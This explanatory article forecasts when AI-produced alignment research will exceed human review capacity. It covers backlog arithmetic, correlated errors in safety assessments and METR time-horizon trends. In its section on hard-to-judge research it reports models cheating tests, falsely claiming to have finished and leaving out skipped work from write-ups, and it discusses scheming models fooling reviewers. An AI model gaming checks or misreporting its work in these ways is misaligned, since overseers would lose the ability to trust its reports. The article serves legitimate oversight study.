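# Forecasts of when AI alignment research output will exceed human review capacity

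## What it means for research to exceed review capacity

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and on finding out whether they do. Much of it is experimental. Researchers deliberately train a small model to misbehave and test whether a detection method catches it, build scenarios that give a model an incentive to lie, or probe a model's internal workings for signs of a hidden goal. The rest is closer to argument about what a clean result on today's models implies about stronger ones, and whether a given test measures what matters. AI companies rely on this work when they decide whether a new model is safe enough to release or to use internally.

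Until recently, people did nearly all alignment research, and other people checked it. AI agents, which are language models set up to run code and carry out long tasks on their own, have started to change that. Given a description and some supervision, they can write the code for an experiment, run it and plot the results, according to *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. Research output can now grow as fast as companies can run more agents, but the number of people able to judge it grows only as fast as people learn the field. Research may eventually exceed review capacity because there is too much to read or because the work has become too hard to judge, and knowing when one will happen is little help in predicting the other.

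### Who checks alignment research now

Most checking happens inside the organisation that did the work. Colleagues read one another's code and drafts, and a research lead decides which results to believe. People still make the consequential decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. These people include chief scientists, chief executives, members of safety committees and the officers who run a company's safety policy. Such decisions call for an overall safety assessment, which combines many pieces of evidence into a judgement of how likely a model is to be safe. The assessment may be a long document, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's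 AI Security Institute, notes that it may also be as loose as a survey of research staff.

Outside evaluators, including Apollo, the UK institute and the measurement organisation METR, test models directly. Referees also review published research, mostly for machine-learning conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest, received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. Its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes how hard it was to find enough reviewers. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) puts the number of reviewers in 2025 at more than 20,000.

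Few of them work on alignment. In *an alignment journal coming soon*, MacKinlay and Riedel announce a journal for the field, partly because some kinds of alignment work lack an appropriate pool of reviewers. A follow-up post, *an alignment journal features and policies*, describes problems with each existing type of venue. Traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with the alignment literature. Conferences draw on a restricted pool of reviewers who are rushed and weakly motivated. Workshops filter poorly, and online forums are very fast but provide little deep expert attention except to the most popular posts.

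Few people could do this reviewing. Transformer reports an estimate that about 100 researchers worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2018, and about 600 by 2025. As a count of possible reviewers, 600 may be too high, because not everyone who works on catastrophic risk does alignment research, or too low, because such a count can easily miss academics who do relevant work under another label. These researchers also can't all review everything, because someone who studies the internal workings of language models may be unable to referee a proof in learning theory.

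Reviewing also takes researchers' time away from research. *an alignment journal features and policies* suggests that researchers should spend varying shares of their working hours on reviewing, from 0 to 25%. If all 600 researchers spent 25% of a 40-hour week on it, the field would have 6,000 hours of review a week across all topics and companies. If they spent 10%, it would have 2,400.

### Too much to read, too hard to judge

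Review capacity is the amount of research that qualified people can check to a stated standard in a given time. The definition needs a standard because reviewers could clear any queue by skimming. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), an economic model of peer review, distinguishes review depth, the intensity of scrutiny, from verification load, the reviewer time this scrutiny takes. If an editor holds depth constant, the load grows with output. When reviewer hours are fixed, depth falls instead, and *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) calculates that with k times as many manuscripts, each gets about 1/k of the checking.

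The **volume limit** is the point at which checking all new output would take more expert hours than are available. A team can pass it and still work safely by checking a random sample, as factories have long done with goods. Suppose its agents finish 640 reports a week and its reviewers have time for 80. If the reviewers choose those 80 at random and check them properly, a fault present in 5% of all reports will turn up in the sample about 98% of the time, and a fault present in 2% about 80% of the time. The team can then stop the agents, find the cause and rerun the affected work.

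Sampling is much less likely to catch an error that appears in only one report. If one of the 640 reports is wrong, the reviewers have a one-in-eight chance of picking it. Sampling therefore suits research in which faults recur and no single report matters much. A result that a deployment decision depends on needs a full check, however long the queue is.

Who picks the sample for human review also matters. Pistillo and colleagues report that automated monitors at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. These transcripts record what agents did rather than research findings, so the figures describe a task related to research review. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts before people read any, so the 50 are not a random sample, and a fault that the monitors miss is unlikely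 to reach a human reader.

Some authors doubt that reviewers will keep sampling honestly under this pressure. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) concludes that when review capacity is limited and submitters can easily expand their output, review becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds capacity. It proposes limiting how much work enters review. A journal can do that only by turning submitters away. A company that owns the agents producing the research can run fewer of them, but this slows its research, and its competitors may not do the same.

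The **difficulty limit** is the point at which experts can no longer reliably tell good output from bad, however long they take. Research can reach this limit even when there is no backlog. Suppose a company's agents produce only one document in three months, the overall safety assessment for the next model, and its ten best researchers do nothing else in that time but read it, with hours to spare. If the conclusion depends on how far a hundred experiments share the same flaw, and none of the ten can tell, they would still be guessing. Bowkis and colleagues class this kind of judgement as a fuzzy task, one without clear criteria of success, on which competent experts may disagree. Similarly, another month of reading would do little to help average crowd workers evaluate new work in string theory, and Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, finds it hard to see how AI help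 would let them do it.

In practice, one limit can make the other worse. Correlated errors are harder to spot when an assessment cites a far larger body of AI research, which is why Bowkis and colleagues list research volume among the causes of undetected mistakes. They also expect individual studies to grow more complex as agents improve. Review time per study would then rise for a while before reaching the difficulty limit, where reviewers could not judge a study to the required standard however many hours they spent.

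**Deference** means acting on an AI system's judgement without being able to check it independently. It is a choice, and reaching either limit doesn't force a company to make it. A company past the difficulty limit can decline to use the model, while one well short of that limit may still end up deferring if it gives up the staff and tools it would need to check the model's work.

Carlsmith uses the term "hand-off" only for the point at which people no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring the safety or quality of the research. Pistillo and colleagues use it for a gradual process, which they divide into delegating work, delegating review and delegating decisions. Their evidence suggests that companies have delegated most of the work and are quickly delegating review, while people still set the higher-level directions. Nobody has an agreed way to tell when deferring to AI would be justified.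 Alignment researchers told Transformer that they had no standard test of whether an AI system is ready to do alignment research.

### When a backlog starts

For the volume limit, simple arithmetic gives a date. Suppose that output starts at N items a week and doubles every d months, that each item takes h hours to review, and that reviewers have H hours a week between them. After t months the agents produce N × 2^(t/d) items a week, and checking them all takes h times as many hours. The backlog starts when those hours reach H, which happens at

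t = d × log₂(H / (N × h))

The fraction inside the logarithm is how many times over the reviewers could check the present output. Its logarithm is the number of doublings it takes for output to reach review capacity, and multiplying by d converts that number to months.

In an example with invented numbers, agents produce 10 items a week that each take 5 hours to review, and a team of forty people has 400 hours a week for review, ten per person. Review takes 50 of those hours at the start, so output can grow eightfold before it exceeds capacity. If output doubles every four months, it reaches that limit after 12 months, and a backlog starts to build. The team would have little warning, since its reviewers would still have half their review hours free after eight months.

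| Illustrative case | Backlog starts after |
|---|---|
| The example as above | 12 months |
| Twice as many reviewers | 16 months |
| Half the review time per item | 16 months |
| 6,000 reviewer hours a week instead of 400 | about 28 months |
| Reviewer numbers double every 32 months | about 14 months |
| Review time per item doubles every 12 months | 9 months |
| Output doubles every 8 months instead of 4 | 24 months |

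Doubling the number of reviewers, which would be very hard, delays the date by four months, and so does halving the review time. Even the 6,000 hours that the whole field might supply at most, fifteen times the team's own, would delay it by less than sixteen months. If the number of reviewers doubled every 32 months, roughly the pace at which the field grew from 100 to 600 people, the delay would be less than two months. The date depends only on the logarithm of reviewer hours and review time, but it is proportional to the doubling time of output, so halving the growth rate of output delays it by a full year.

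Harder work, by contrast, uses up the margin sooner. If review time per item doubles every 12 months, the reviewers' load grows each month by a quarter of a doubling from volume and a twelfth from difficulty, or a third in total. The three doublings of margin then last nine months instead of twelve.

Once the backlog starts, it grows quickly. In the original example, four months after the crossing, agents produce 160 items a week and reviewers can read only 80. By then about 600 unread items have piled up, which would take the entire pool of reviewers nearly eight weeks to read. A year after the crossing, agents produce 640 items a week, and reviewers who tried to read them all would have less than 40 minutes for an item that needs five hours.

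The formula treats reviewers as interchangeable, but they are not. ACL Rolling Review, the shared refereeing system of the main conferences on language processing, reported uneven growth between its January and May 2026 cycles in *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026). Submissions rose from 10,518 to 17,087 and reviewers from 8,633 to 10,636, but qualified area chairs, the senior people who oversee the reviewers, rose only from 1,415 to 1,424. A research team in the same position should run the calculation separately for each group whose approval it needs and plan for the earliest resulting date.

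The value of h is also easy to understate, especially when AI tools do part of the reading. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) recommends that anyone who deploys such tools measure both throughput and the human work that reliable decisions still require. The time people spend verifying an AI reviewer's comments or settling disagreements belongs in h.

### Why review becomes the constraint

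Review runs short because companies have sped up the work around it. The general principle is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing: the step that does not speed up sets the overall pace. If a share p of a job runs s times faster and the remainder runs as before, the whole job runs

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster, and never more than 1/(1 − p) times, however large s becomes. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) carries this over to AI-assisted work, with agents in the place of processors and human thinking as the step that stays slow. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which concerns chip design, gives a sobering case. If writing a candidate design takes 20% of the time and AI does it twenty times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of only 1.235, and infinite speed would bring 1.25.

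Research projects may divide up differently. Suppose, again for illustration, that review takes 20% of a project and agents do the other 80% twenty times faster. The project then runs about 4.2 times faster, and review takes five-sixths of the total time. Doubling the agents' speed again would raise the overall speedup only to about 4.5 times, while halving the review time instead would raise it to about 7.1. The better the agents get, the more a company gains by cutting review, which is why Pistillo and colleagues warn that each step towards full automation brings a larger gain than the last. They cite Anthropic's observation that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* applies Amdahl's law to the company itself, where human code review had become a bottleneck.

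Amdahl's law limits speed only where work has to wait for review, and *Between Spark and Silicon* concedes that real workflows are not serial. Carlsmith describes an arrangement in which automated alignment research continues while people evaluate the output as it appears and step in only when they find a problem. This removes the limit on speed but adds no reviewer hours, so unreviewed work accumulates and new experiments build on results that nobody has checked. *The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions another way around the limit, Gustafson's law, under which extra power is used to take on more problems in the same time rather than to finish the old ones sooner, but this gives reviewers more to read.

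### What the published forecasts date

No published forecast appears to date the volume limit or the difficulty limit for alignment research, but forecasters have dated related events. Some extrapolate the length of task that AI can complete, and Anthropic expects that, if the trend holds, AI could be able to complete tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. Others forecast when AI companies will have automated coders, which would take over their programming, or automated researchers, which would also choose the experiments and interpret them. Pistillo and colleagues interpret AI companies as expecting that between 2027 and 2028 AI agents will develop their successors with no human direction, review or authorisation. This would be a form of deference, and it could happen years after the volume limit is reached, or before then at a company that had stopped trying to check the work.

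None of these supplies d, the doubling time of research output. Nobody seems to have measured it directly for alignment research, and the available stand-ins measure other things. Anthropic puts the doubling time for task length at about four months, but an agent that can work twice as long may produce one larger report rather than two. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday, but this measures effort at one moment rather than findings over time. *The Verification Bottleneck* cites estimates that researchers' manuscript output rose by 24 to 89% after they adopted language models, depending on the field and the researcher, but these estimates don't give a continuing rate of growth. NeurIPS submissions took a little over four years to double, but most of them have nothing to do with alignment.

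Output from AI agents probably grows faster than conference submissions, but how much faster is a guess, and the date depends on this growth rate more than on anything else in the formula. With the example's eightfold margin, the backlog would start in one year if output doubled every four months, but in more than twelve years if output grew at the pace of NeurIPS submissions.

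## Alignment research that reviewers cannot reliably judge

Alignment research can become too difficult for reviewers to judge reliably even when there is no backlog. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen with AI-produced research even if the agents doing it are not trying to sabotage it. They set aside scheming, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues a goal its developers did not intend, and ask which errors reviewers could still miss.

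Bowkis and colleagues picture a chain of agents, each more capable than the last. People and many copies of the current agent study the next one and produce an overall safety assessment, in this case an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. If the risk looks low enough, the company deploys that agent, which then helps assess its successor. Sometimes the researchers will find no way to make the next agent safe, but they will at least know that they have failed. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about research that looks convincing but contains unnoticed errors, leading the company to deploy a dangerous agent believing it is safe.

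### From test results to a judgement about safety

Research tasks range from crisp to fuzzy. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are crisp tasks, because people can verify success and experts agree on the right answer. Deciding what a paper implies is fuzzy. People can judge some fuzzy tasks reliably. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't define a bus. Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task "hard to supervise" when human judgement of it is systematically flawed. A company could average out random mistakes by asking more reviewers, but that wouldn't remove a bias that all the reviewers share.

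One such task is deciding what a test result implies about alignment. Researchers trying to make models more capable can usually measure what they want by running a model on a benchmark, then adjust its training. Alignment researchers can't put a powerful model where it could do serious harm and count how often it does, so they measure proxies, such as answers to honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the lies told by a small model trained to lie on command. It might not catch the lies of a larger model that had learned to deceive by itself. That depends on how similar the two kinds of lying are inside the models, which rerunning the experiment wouldn't show.

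Research that looks easy to check can also depend on judgement. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour must choose which behaviours to look for, build scenarios that might provoke them, interpret ambiguous transcripts and decide what to report. A reviewer could check every line of its code and find no errors, even if the agent had left out the most important behaviour.

### Ten studies with one assumption

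Reviewers must also combine the evidence from separate studies, and they can get this wrong even when every study is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next agent is not scheming, but that all assume the same theory of agent behaviour. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers are undermined. Their example has no figures, but invented ones can illustrate how large the effect can be.

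Suppose a company starts with a 20% probability that its next model is scheming, or odds of 1 to 4. In each study, a model that isn't scheming is twice as likely to pass as one that is, so each pass halves the odds of scheming. After ten passes, the odds are 1 to 4,096, a probability of about 0.02%.

Now suppose the studies share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, a scheming model passes every test as easily as any other. Ten passes from a scheming model are then much less surprising. Relative to a model that isn't scheming, their probability is not 1/1,024 but

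0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101

Multiplying the starting odds by this figure gives a probability of scheming of about 2.5%, roughly a hundred times the first estimate.

| Studies passed | Probability of scheming if the studies are independent | Probability if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.4% |

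Another ten studies of the same kind would add almost nothing, however quickly agents produced them. Work on the assumption would help far more. If it cut the chance that the assumption is wrong from 10% to 1%, the probability of scheming after ten studies would fall to about 0.3%. But someone has to estimate that chance, and experts may disagree. An expert who put it at 30% would read the same ten papers and report a 7% risk of scheming.

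Reviewers of a real assessment wouldn't have a list of its shared assumptions. Some are easy to find, such as when two papers use the same technique. Others involve a group of papers in which no two are obviously related. More can arise when a new model gains an ability that earlier work had ruled out. A company could ask an agent to pick a few key papers and base the assessment on those, but as Bowkis and colleagues point out, it would then be trusting the agent's choice. Safety engineers have proposed Bayesian belief networks, which map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. These could help with the arithmetic, but only for the dependencies that someone has thought to include.

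### Why AI errors may be harder to catch

Human researchers also make errors of judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiments and special relativity led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to think reviewers will do worse at judging research produced by AI.

Developers train agents partly on human approval. This optimisation pressure rewards good research where people judge it well, but it also rewards flawed work where they share a blind spot, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents also make mistakes that no human colleague would. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, and the model under test could infer the test's purpose from the filename. A reviewer used to human work may never check the filename.

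AI agents are more alike than people are. Copies of one model share their weights and training data, so agreement between two copies is weaker evidence than agreement between two people. The volume of research also makes shared errors harder to spot. Some solutions for very capable systems may rest on concepts that people can't follow at all. This would be the clearest case of difficulty limiting review, although nobody has yet shown that such a solution exists or is necessary.

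These errors could also spread. People now define most of the measures that agents try to improve. Once agents define their own, a hidden flaw in one measure will affect every later study that optimises for it.

Current models already misreport their work. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues take the first figure from Anthropic and the second from OpenAI. The figures measure different behaviours, so they can't be used to judge which model is more trustworthy. Impossible tasks are also an extreme case, and the testers knew the right answer. The results show that models will pass off failure as success, but not how often reviewers would fail to notice this in research.

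Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a 2026 essay by Ryan Greenblatt, comes closer to research conditions. Greenblatt describes his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, much of it on long tasks that are hard to check. The models often stopped early, claimed to have finished and played down what they had left out. On a small project that involved reproducing a published paper, Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts without mentioning this in its write-up. Models tended to skip the harder parts, where a failure would have shown. He thinks models are improving faster at making their work look good than at the work itself, especially where checking is hard.

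Separate AI reviewers helped, but write-ups sometimes persuaded them too. A run that cheated could even get a better review than one that had made more progress, because its write-up could report more impressive results.

This is one researcher's experience, mostly with two models from one company that he pushed close to their limits. He found Opus 4.6 noticeably better than its predecessor. Many of the faults were also easy to expose, because when he asked a model whether it had followed all its instructions, it typically answered that it hadn't. A reviewer who knows to ask that question is still far from the point where the work is too difficult to judge.

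He expects commercial pressure to reduce the problem on tasks like his own. He gives about a 70% chance that the problem will be greatly reduced there within a year, and about a 45% chance that it will be almost completely gone. He thinks something similar will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is not much easier than doing it. If he is right, models will seem more reliable to most users every month, while people who rely on them for the hardest alignment questions will see much less improvement.

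Science usually recovers from its errors because later work exposes them. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't rely on this, since a company that trusts an overoptimistic assessment may deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is more hopeful. He argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. This works for faults that show up in use while models are still too weak to do great harm, but not for faults that first appear in a model capable of catastrophe. How many faults are of the second kind is a matter of judgement.

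### Judging the work or judging its source

A reviewer who can't judge a piece of work may still have reasons to trust whoever produced it. Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which considers who produced it and how. A physicist can check a string theory textbook by working through its claims, while everyone else has to rely on the authors' reputation and the peer review behind it.

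Most real judgements mix the two. A detailed, consistent alibi may convince a detective, but only because the suspect seems unable to invent one. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if the suspect were vastly more intelligent. Similarly, a code review that catches honest mistakes may be good enough for most colleagues' work but useless if a colleague is deliberately hiding something.

Reviewers can find AI research harder to judge than human research of the same quality. They usually have good reason to believe that a colleague was trying to get things right. They have less evidence of this for an AI system, so their judgment depends more on the paper itself.

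Carlsmith thinks researchers can get some of the missing evidence by studying how models generalise. Suppose people can mark physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They could train a model on level 1, test it on level 2, and use the result to estimate how far to trust it on level 3. If they could also reliably identify the model's aims by looking inside it, they might trust work that they couldn't follow. All this assumes that the model isn't scheming, because a schemer could do well on every problem that people can mark and cheat on the rest.

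Bowkis and colleagues have doubts even about models that aren't scheming. Researchers can measure how well a skill carries over to a harder task only if someone can mark the harder task. In the physics example, they can measure the result at level 2 but can only extrapolate to level 3. To trust that extrapolation, they would need either a well-tested theory of how models generalise or some other way of marking level 3. Carlsmith's method can therefore extend trust some distance beyond what reviewers can check, but nobody knows how far.

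Employers rely on a similar mixture when they hire people more able than themselves. A manager may get excellent work from an engineer whose calculations she can't follow, though there is some risk that it only looks good because she judges it poorly. She checks references, starts with small jobs and asks other engineers. This suggests that people don't need to match an AI system's ability to get useful research from it. A company can also test a model more thoroughly than an employer could test an applicant, for instance by running it through the same situation a thousand times with small changes. But a company that misjudges a model can end up with many bad workers instead of one, because it can run as many copies as it chooses, and it may use some of them to assess the next model.

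### Whether checking is easier than producing

Plans to automate alignment research often assume that people can recognise good work they couldn't have produced. In 2022 Leike proposed building a "minimal viable product" for alignment, an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning its more capable successors. People could then leave part of the problem to the system, as long as they could recognise which of its proposals were good.

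The comments under *A minimal viable product for alignment*, the forum post that presented the idea, contain a long dispute over this assumption. One commenter objected that developers who optimise for proposals that look promising to a reviewer also optimise for proposals that fool the reviewer. Someone replied that this depends on the field: recognising good work is far easier than producing it in mathematics, physics and computer science, but not much easier in some other fields, where everything rests on complicated judgements. They placed alignment somewhere in the middle. Another explanation in the comments was that the fields where checking is easy have precise formulations of what they study, which alignment doesn't have yet.

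One participant supposed that, among all texts of 10,000 bits (roughly 200 words), 2^200 look like promising alignment proposals and only 2^100 of these are correct. A system that chose at random among the promising ones would be right once in 2^100 attempts. More careful review would shrink the promising set, perhaps to 2^150 if Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, thought about a proposal for five years, according to a guess in a follow-up comment. A random choice would then be right about once in a quadrillion attempts.

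These numbers are guesses, and nobody writes proposals by picking them at random. As another reply noted, the same argument would apply to human authors, and it would be odd to conclude that almost everything persuasive that alignment researchers write is wrong. The argument's stronger point is that selecting more strictly for proposals that look sound doesn't favour true ones over merely persuasive ones. Something else has to, and with human authors it is largely that they are trying to be right. One commenter observed that human proposals may contain honest mistakes, but nobody has selected them to look sound while being unsound.

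Leike agreed in his reply in the thread that people will eventually find it very difficult to tell good AI-written proposals from ones that only look good. He considered it tolerable to reject good proposals, because a company can use more computing power to generate others, but not to accept bad ones. He thought it unlikely that unaided people could avoid accepting bad proposals, though he wasn't sure they would fail with the first systems able to do useful alignment research. He was more optimistic about people who check proposals with AI help.

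Even if checking proposals is far easier than producing good ones, most of the proposals a company accepts can be wrong when good ones are rare. Suppose reviewers accept 90% of good proposals and only 5% of bad ones. If half the proposals they see are good, about 95% of those they accept will be good, but if only one in a hundred is good, that share falls to about 15%. Training AI on the reviewers' approval would make this worse by raising the share of bad proposals they accept above 5%.

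Commenters disagreed about whether cryptography shows that checking work is easier than producing it. One thought it obvious that recognising a good cipher is easier than designing one. Another guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that cryptographers had already put into learning what makes a cipher good, and added that nobody has proved AES secure. On this view, checking looks easy only after a field has spent decades learning how to do it, and alignment researchers have not had that time.

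The premise also has exceptions. Encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than deciding whether a scribble is your signature. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, where such examples came up, Leike claims that the premise still holds for academic research, including alignment research. He is probably right about much of that research, but a claim about the whole field doesn't show that the premise holds for its hardest parts.

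### Which research reaches the limit first

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. The easiest kind to check is what he calls "number go up" research, where the main question is whether a score improved. "Normal science", which for him includes mathematics as well as experimental fields, is harder. People check it against data, new predictions and formal rules, and they have a good record of doing so. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or predictions about the distant future, is the hardest. Reviewers can only think and argue about it, and people have a weaker record here, with disagreements that last for generations.

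Some alignment research can be scored, such as a method that makes models lie less often. Other research is experimental. In one experiment, training models on insecure code made them misbehave in unrelated ways. Carlsmith thinks people can judge experiments like this about as well as they judge biology or physics, and repeat them much faster. Work on what agency is, how a future system might go wrong, or a company's overall safety strategy is mostly conceptual.

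Bowkis and colleagues are less comfortable with the middle group. They would accept that an experiment on insecure code can be sound, but what it implies about a stronger model is a fuzzy question that no available experiment can answer. Their disagreement with Carlsmith is narrower than it looks, since Carlsmith agrees that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, is at least partly conceptual because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

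Both accounts suggest a similar order in which kinds of research will become too difficult for reviewers to judge reliably. Conceptual research and overall safety assessments are likely to be first. Some conceptual work may already be too difficult, given that alignment researchers disagree about which of the field's existing work is any good. Conclusions about stronger models would come next, followed by experimental results. Reviewers should be able to judge proofs, code and improvements in a score for longest, although a proof can be valid but irrelevant, and a score can rise for the wrong reasons.

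The two limits, reviewers' time and the difficulty of the work, will then affect different research. Agents can produce many experiments, each of which people can check, so reviewers of experiments are likely to run out of time first. Overall safety assessments are few enough for people to read in full, so they are likely to become too difficult to judge before they become too numerous to review.

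Carlsmith hopes that companies could first automate the experimental work, which people can check, and then use it to run huge numbers of experiments on better ways to check the rest. For example, they might plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. If this worked, reviewers could judge more difficult research. But the experiments would take time, and the companies would be building more capable agents meanwhile.

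This is one reason the argument yields no date. Another is that nobody has measured what share of serious errors reviewers catch, or how that share changes from one generation of agents to the next. The rates of cheating and false claims can't substitute for this measurement, because they include only failures that somebody noticed. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment that would come closer. One team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team tries to find them with other agents' help. If the experiment were repeated with each new generation and the second team found fewer errors each time, researchers would have a trend to extrapolate, at least for the kinds of error that an agent can be told to plant.

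## Extrapolating from the length of tasks AI can complete

METR tracks the length of tasks that AI agents can complete by estimating each model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Forecasters extrapolate the trend in time horizons to estimate when agents will be able to do a week or a month of work by themselves. These estimates help reviewers anticipate how much work an agent will hand over at once, but not when reviewers will fall behind.

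### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's current task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a person anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. To measure a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals to complete it as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. These professionals average about five years of relevant experience, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate.

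Each model then attempts every task several times, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Models pass most of the shortest tasks and fewer of the longer ones. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) describes the curve it fits to this decline. The probability that a model completes a task of length t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h and β differ from model to model. When t equals h the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the length at which the model succeeds with probability p:

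h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and METR's figures imply a β of about 0.6. At an 80% success rate, the ratio of failures to successes is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. An agent with that horizon may have much more or less than a 50% chance of success on a particular two-hour task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

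| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
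| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

The dates are release dates, except for the early version of Mythos Preview, where the date is that of METR's evaluation in March. The first five estimates come from METR (2026), which announced the new set of tasks in January. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

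### Three doubling times

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent estimates of the doubling time are shorter, mainly because they use data from a later starting date. In January 2026 METR gave a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's figure of roughly four months lies between the last two. Its examples, which run from four minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 two years later, imply a faster doubling, about every 3.2 months.

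The choice of tasks also affects the estimated doubling time. With its earlier tasks, METR had estimated that the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new tasks lowered its estimates of task length for older models and raised them for recent ones, so the trend became steeper.

METR calculated the 89-day doubling time before it found that an extra term in its fitting method had made every curve slightly too shallow. METR corrected this on 3 March 2026, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, while GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 are more than six doublings apart, so the corrected doubling time is probably only a little longer.

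In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain. If METR had misjudged all the human times by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. That wouldn't affect the doubling time, because multiplying every horizon by the same amount doesn't change how fast they grow. The doubling time could still be wrong if the errors are larger for long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks.

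Successive doublings of task length may also not be equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length on either side of that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models would have seemed to improve faster than they did as they crossed that range, which could make a trend fitted across it misleading. This doesn't explain the most recent growth, which was entirely above 30 minutes. In the year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the estimates rose twelvefold, doubling every three to four months.

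Critics have questioned whether the data can support these extrapolations. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where the best models made their progress in 2025. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the tasks as contrived and the sample of human testers as small and biased. Adding tasks would fix the first problem, but realistic tasks are harder to make because they seldom come with a program that can grade them.

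### When the horizon would reach a week and a month

A horizon that starts at 16 hours and doubles every d months reaches L hours after d × log₂(L/16) months. A 40-hour working week is 1.3 doublings away from 16 hours, and a month of 167 working hours is 3.4 doublings away. Counting from March 2026 gives these dates for the 50% horizon:

| Doubling time | One week (40 hours) | Two weeks (80 hours) | One month (167 hours) |
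|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | July 2026 | October 2026 | January 2027 |
| 4 months (Anthropic) | August 2026 | turn of 2026–27 | May 2027 |
| 131 days (trend since 2023) | September 2026 | January 2027 | June 2027 |
| 7 months (trend since 2019) | turn of 2026–27 | July 2027 | March 2028 |

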